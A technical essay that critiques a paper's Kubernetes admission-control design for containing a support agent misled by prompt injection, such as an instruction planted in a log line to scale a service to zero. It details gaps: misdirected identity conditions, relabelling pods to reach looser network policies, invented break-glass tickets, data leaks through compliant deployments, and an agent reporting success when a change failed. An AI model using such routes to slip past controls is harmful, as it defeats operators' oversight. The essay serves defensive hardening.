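An admission policy that lists only `deployments` doesn't run on requests from `kubectl scale`, the usual scaling command, because the command sends a small object called Scale to a separate address, `deployments/scale`. Red Hat's *CAPI / MAPI MachineSet VAPs don't cover the scale subresource* describes this fault in OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes, where scale requests bypassed two policies meant to protect the objects that set how many machines a cluster has. Another program would later reverse the change, but the cluster could have created or deleted machines by then. Kyverno's *Restrict Scale*, an example from an open-source policy engine,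 covers both direct edits and scale requests for this reason.

Podala Narasimha's policy also lists both addresses, but its third rule accepts any request that omits the number of copies. This is harmless for a deployment, where Kubernetes defaults to one. In a Scale object, a missing number means zero, and Kubernetes' own software tends to omit the field when its value is zero. The rule may therefore allow an ordinary request to scale to zero, which it was written to block. Requiring the number to be both present and positive fixes this. An administrator can test the rule by sending `kubectl scale --replicas=0 --dry-run=server` from a restricted account.

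### Whose account the API server checks

The example policy applies only if the requester's user name starts with `system:serviceaccount:agents:`. In Podala Narasimha's architecture, however, tool servers, not agents, call the API server, using accounts in a separate namespace. When the support agent asks to scale the export service to zero, the request reaches the API server from `system:serviceaccount:tools:deployer`. The condition is false, so the API server skips the policy without reporting an error.

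The rule would rarely run even on the accounts it names. The architecture gives agents no access to the API server, so their accounts should have no right to change anything, and RBAC would refuse their requests before admission control began. The published policy takes effect only if somebody has given an agent's account rights it shouldn't have.

This weakens two of the paper's claims. Podala Narasimha counts admission control as the last barrier against an instruction, planted in a log line, for an agent to scale the checkout service to zero. With this condition, the change would go through if the gateway were misconfigured. He also argues that the rule still holds if an attacker calls the API server directly with a stolen token. That is true of a token from the `agents` namespace but not of one from the deployment tool server, which is more useful to an attacker.

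The omission is probably an oversight, because elsewhere the paper calls for bindings that match agent and tool identities. A binding can't do this, since it selects requests by the object and namespace they concern. The condition has to go into the policy:

`request.userInfo.groups.exists(g, g in ['system:serviceaccounts:agents', 'system:serviceaccounts:tools'])`

Kubernetes puts every service account in a group for its namespace, so this expression is true for accounts in either namespace. Adding a separate condition for `tools` instead would disable the policy, because all match conditions must be true and no account belongs to both namespaces.

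| Source of the change | Account the API server checks | Published rule | Rule extended to `tools` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the agent's pod, with a token from `agents` | The agent's | Applies | Applies |
| Deployment tool server | The tool server's | Skipped | Applies |
| Deployment tool server impersonating an employee | The employee's | Skipped | Skipped |
| GitOps controller, after a merge | The controller's | Skipped | Skipped |
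| Kubernetes' own controller, creating the pods | The controller's | Skipped | Skipped |

Impersonation, which Podala Narasimha recommends for limiting an agent to its user's rights, defeats the extended rule as well. The request reaches admission under the employee's name, so the policy can't distinguish the agent's change from a command the employee typed. When the tool server impersonates someone, it could also add a group such as `via-agent` to the request for the policy to match. This works as long as the tool server always adds the group, so it protects against a misled agent but not against an attacker who controls the tool server.

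The extended rule applies to everyone who uses the deployment tool server. If engineers use the server for their own work, the company should run a second copy for them under a separate account.

### When a GitOps controller makes the change

In GitOps, a code repository holds the cluster's intended configuration. The agent opens a pull request, and once an engineer merges it, a controller such as Argo CD or Flux sends the change to the API server. Podala Narasimha prefers this route for most changes.

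The API server then normally checks the controller's account, so conditions on agents or tool servers don't apply. If the agent proposed deleting a deployment and an engineer approved it, the deletion goes ahead. This fits the paper's design, which replaces the ban with human review. But the cluster gives no warning if the engineer overlooks a replica count of zero in a long list of edits.

Adding the controller's account to the condition would be a mistake in most clusters, because the same account applies everyone's merged changes and the rule would also stop engineers from deleting their own services. The company could instead put the agent's proposals in a separate repository folder, with its own controller account that the policy matches. It could also check the proposed files before the merge, when the repository still has a record of who wrote them. A test job could reject any pull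 request from the agent that sets a copy count to zero, unless an engineer adds a label that the agent has no permission to add.

GitOps can also undo changes that the agent makes directly. If the deployment tool raises the memory limit but the repository still has the old value, the controller may restore it a few minutes later. The customer's exports would then fail again, and a new ticket may lead the agent to repeat the repair.

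### Privileged pods, unsigned images and edited policies

Some configurations are dangerous no matter who submits them, so rules against them should apply to every account. Kubernetes (2026) gives a complete example of a rule that refuses privileged containers, which have almost full control of their machine, everywhere except the system namespace `kube-system`. The rule matches pods, which every deployment, job and Sandbox eventually creates, so it applies however the change was submitted.

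The disadvantage of checking pods is that the refusal comes late. If a misled agent tries to make the export service privileged, the API server accepts the deployment and the tool server receives a success response. The API server refuses the new pods only afterwards. The old pods usually keep running, and the agent may tell the support team that the change worked. The tool server should wait until the new pods are running before it returns success.

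Image signing lets a cluster check where a program came from. The company's build system signs the image's digest, a hash of its contents. When a pod request arrives, a webhook looks up the signature and checks it against the company's key. Podala Narasimha suggests the open-source tool cosign for signing and Kyverno or a similar engine for verification. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can't fetch a signature because it makes no outside calls, but it can require that an image's name include a digest and start with the address of the company's registry. The address needs a final slash, because `registry.internal` without one also matches `registry.internal.attacker.example`.

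Emergency overrides can weaken an image check. An older check built into Kubernetes sends a pod's image names to an outside service, along with certain notes that the requester attached to the pod. The documentation suggests using a note with a ticket number to request a "break glass" override in an emergency, and warns that Kubernetes doesn't validate these notes. If the outside service accepted them without verification, a misled agent that can write complete deployment definitions could invent a ticket number and run any image.

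| Change | Rule | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged pod | Refuse privileged containers for every account | Pods in an exempt namespace |
| Unsigned image | Refuse images without a valid company signature | A signed image started with a harmful command |
| Scaling to zero | Refuse zero copies from the agent's tool servers | A memory limit so low that the service crashes under load |
| Edit to a network policy or role binding | Refuse all such edits from the agent's tool servers | A label that brings a pod under a looser network policy |

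Podala Narasimha's example policy doesn't cover network policies or role bindings. He relies on RBAC to withhold the right to edit them, which is the better first control. An admission rule helps if someone later grants a broad role by accident. But the agent can bypass a network policy without editing it. If some policy lets pods labelled `web-proxy` reach the internet, the agent could use the deployment tool to add that label to the export service's pods.

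### Compliant changes that leak data

A workload can meet all of these rules and still leak customer data. The two methods described earlier that use a complete deployment definition, printing a Secret to the log and posting a customer record from a start-up command, both work with the company's own signed image and need no special privileges.

A stricter rule can close these routes by comparing each updated object with the existing version, which Kubernetes supplies as `oldObject`. The company could let the tool server's account change the memory limit and the number of copies, and require everything else to stay the same, including images, commands, environment variables, volumes, labels and the service account. The policy would also have to refuse new deployments from that account, because they have no earlier version to compare. This is the most useful admission rule for the support agent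 because it permits the one repair the agent needs. It wouldn't suit a coding agent, whose job is to change images.

The comparison covers only the objects that the policy matches. If the export service reads its destination address from a ConfigMap, which holds settings, anyone allowed to edit the ConfigMap can redirect the exports without changing the deployment.

Admission control also can't stop harm that happens without a new request to the API server. For example, a signed program can download instructions after it starts. Podala Narasimha addresses this with tools that monitor running programs, including Tetragon, which can kill a sandboxed process when it tries to open a service account token. Admission rules also don't apply to changes outside the cluster, such as edits to the customer database or the company's cloud account.

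A new admission rule does not change objects that the cluster has already stored. For example, an optional built-in check in Kubernetes refuses new uses of a risky network setting but leaves existing uses alone. A new rule on pods can also cause trouble much later, because a privileged pod older than the rule keeps running until its machine fails, and then the API server refuses its replacement. Before enforcing a rule, the company should search for existing violations and run the rule for a few weeks with the binding set to warn and record. The audit log would then contain every request that the rule would have refused, including the agent's.

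### When a check fails

A rule can fail to produce an answer, for example because it refers to a field that the object doesn't have. Each policy's `failurePolicy` setting controls what happens after such an error. `Fail`, the default, treats the error as a violation of the rule, and `Ignore` lets the request continue. According to the Kubernetes reference page, the setting has no effect when a rule runs without error and returns false.

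| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| A rule's answer is no | The binding's action: refuse, warn or record |
| A rule produces an error, with `Fail` | The same action |
| A rule produces an error, with `Ignore` | The request continues |
| A match condition is false | The API server skips the policy, whatever the setting |
| A match condition produces an error and none is false | `Fail` refuses the request; `Ignore` skips the policy |
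| The policy can't find its parameter object, such as a list of allowed registries | The binding either accepts the request or applies `failurePolicy` |

`Fail` gives no protection against the identity mistake, because a false condition isn't an error. It also doesn't block anything if the binding only warns and records, so an administrator has to change the binding's action to `Deny` when moving a policy from trial to enforcement.

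Errors are more common with webhooks, because the API server has to reach another service. A signature checker that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If the API server refuses pods during an outage, a crashed export service can't restart, and the signature checker's own pods may not start either unless the rule exempts their namespace. If the API server allows pods instead, an attacker who controls an agent can keep submitting a blocked pod until the checker goes down, or overload the checker. The sample configuration for Kubernetes' older image check allows images when its outside service fails.

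The company can handle errors in the admission check differently depending on who made the request. An agent's change can usually wait an hour, so if the check returns an error on a request from the agent's tool servers, the request should be blocked. When Kubernetes' own controllers create pods to replace failed ones, allowing the pods and sending an alert may do less harm, especially if the image has already passed the check once. That exemption needs care, because the same controllers create the pods for a deployment that the agent has just changed.

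### Policies that someone can delete

Admission policies are objects in the cluster, so anyone with sufficient rights can delete one. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can't match requests to change policies or bindings, because a faulty rule could otherwise lock administrators out of repairing it. The cluster also has no policies in force from when its API server starts until someone creates them, and this gap can be long when the cluster is restored from backup.

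Kubernetes 1.36 introduced an alpha feature that loads policies from files on the API server's disk before the server accepts any requests. These policies can protect policies that aren't loaded from disk. In the project's example, a policy on disk blocks anyone from changing or deleting admission objects with a `protected` label. The administrator has to label the bindings as well as the policies, since deleting an unlabelled binding would disable a protected policy.

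The API server won't start if any file is invalid. If someone later saves an invalid file, the server keeps using the last valid version. Policies on disk can't refer to other objects in the cluster, so a list of allowed registries has to be written into the policy. Clusters with several API servers need the same files on each, because the servers don't copy them to one another. On managed services such as EKS, the provider runs the API server, so a customer can't add the files without the provider's support. Customers there have to rely on RBAC, which should deny every account an agent can use the right to edit admission objects.

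### Configurations that models write

Researchers have published little on how safe model-written Kubernetes configurations are, and apparently nothing on how many unsafe ones admission policies catch. The closest evidence comes from *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (Shaikh, 2026), which tests models on repairing security faults. Shaikh built a test cluster of 36 deployments for an invented healthcare company and planted 31 faults in it, such as plain-text passwords and overly broad roles. He then asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, to write a patch for each fault.

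Each model tried to patch every fault twice, once with only the security scanner's finding and the deployment's current definition, and once with added facts from the running cluster, such as which services call each other, which ports they use and which Secrets the service's account may read. For 25 of the 31 faults, a correct patch depended on such facts.

| Faults | Correct without cluster facts | Correct with cluster facts |
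|---|---|---|
| All 25 that depend on cluster facts | 11 of 99 (11.1%) | 78 of 100 (78.0%) |
| Missing or overly broad network policies | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Passwords built into images | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Overly broad roles | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Pod security and image origin | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| The 6 that don't depend on cluster facts | 23 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

The 88 failures in the first condition matter most for admission control, because they were valid patches that satisfied the scanner but would have broken the service. Some blocked all outgoing traffic, including connections the service needed, and others referred to a Secret that didn't exist. An admission policy tests much the same things as a scanner, so it would have accepted them. If the support agent tightened the export service's network rules by blocking all outgoing traffic, every check would pass and the exports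 would stop.

More information didn't always help. In the pod security group, giving the models the image's digest led three of the four to change an image they should have left alone, which would have cut connections to two other services. With roles, the models often left out the exact name they needed even though they had it.

Shaikh chose most of the faults because fixing them required facts about the cluster, so 11.1% isn't an estimate of how often models write good patches in practice. A program checked each patch for the exact expected value without running it, so it may have marked some working patches as wrong. He tested one cluster and four models, and stronger models are now available. Earlier work reported that a system called LLMSecConfig repaired 94% of 1,000 real configurations, but Shaikh notes that its check covered the form of the patches and not their effect on running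 services.

The support company can test admission control on its own agent with little effort. It can replay the agent's past changes as dry runs, count the refusals, and check how many of the accepted changes an engineer later reversed.

### Pull request review and its cost

A person who knows the service can catch a change that is valid but wrong. However, Podala Narasimha accepts that a misled agent can still propose a subtly harmful change, and that protection then depends on the quality of the review.

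The failures Shaikh describes are hard for a reviewer to catch because the patches look like standard security advice. An engineer who sees only the changed lines lacks the same facts that the models lacked. The pull request should therefore include the services that call the one being changed, the ports it uses and the result of a dry run. Ordinary software should collect these facts, since an agent under an attacker's control could leave some out.

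Review takes engineers' time and delays repairs. If one in ten of the support agent's 200 daily tickets leads to a change, engineers receive 20 pull requests a day, which take two hours to review at six minutes each. A customer whose exports fail at 2 a.m. waits until morning unless somebody is on call. The company can reduce this load by letting the deployment tool make small memory changes directly, while the comparison rule keeps everything else the same. All other changes would still go to review.

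Opening a pull request also carries some risk, although Podala Narasimha's policy lets agents do it without approval. Many repositories automatically test every proposal, so code that a misled agent wrote may run with the test job's credentials before a person has read it. The company should run tests on the agent's proposals without credentials, or only when an engineer starts them. A pull request can also expose sensitive data. If the agent includes a customer's phone number in a proposed start-up command, everyone with access to the repository can read it, and the number may remain in the repository's history after an engineer rejects the change.
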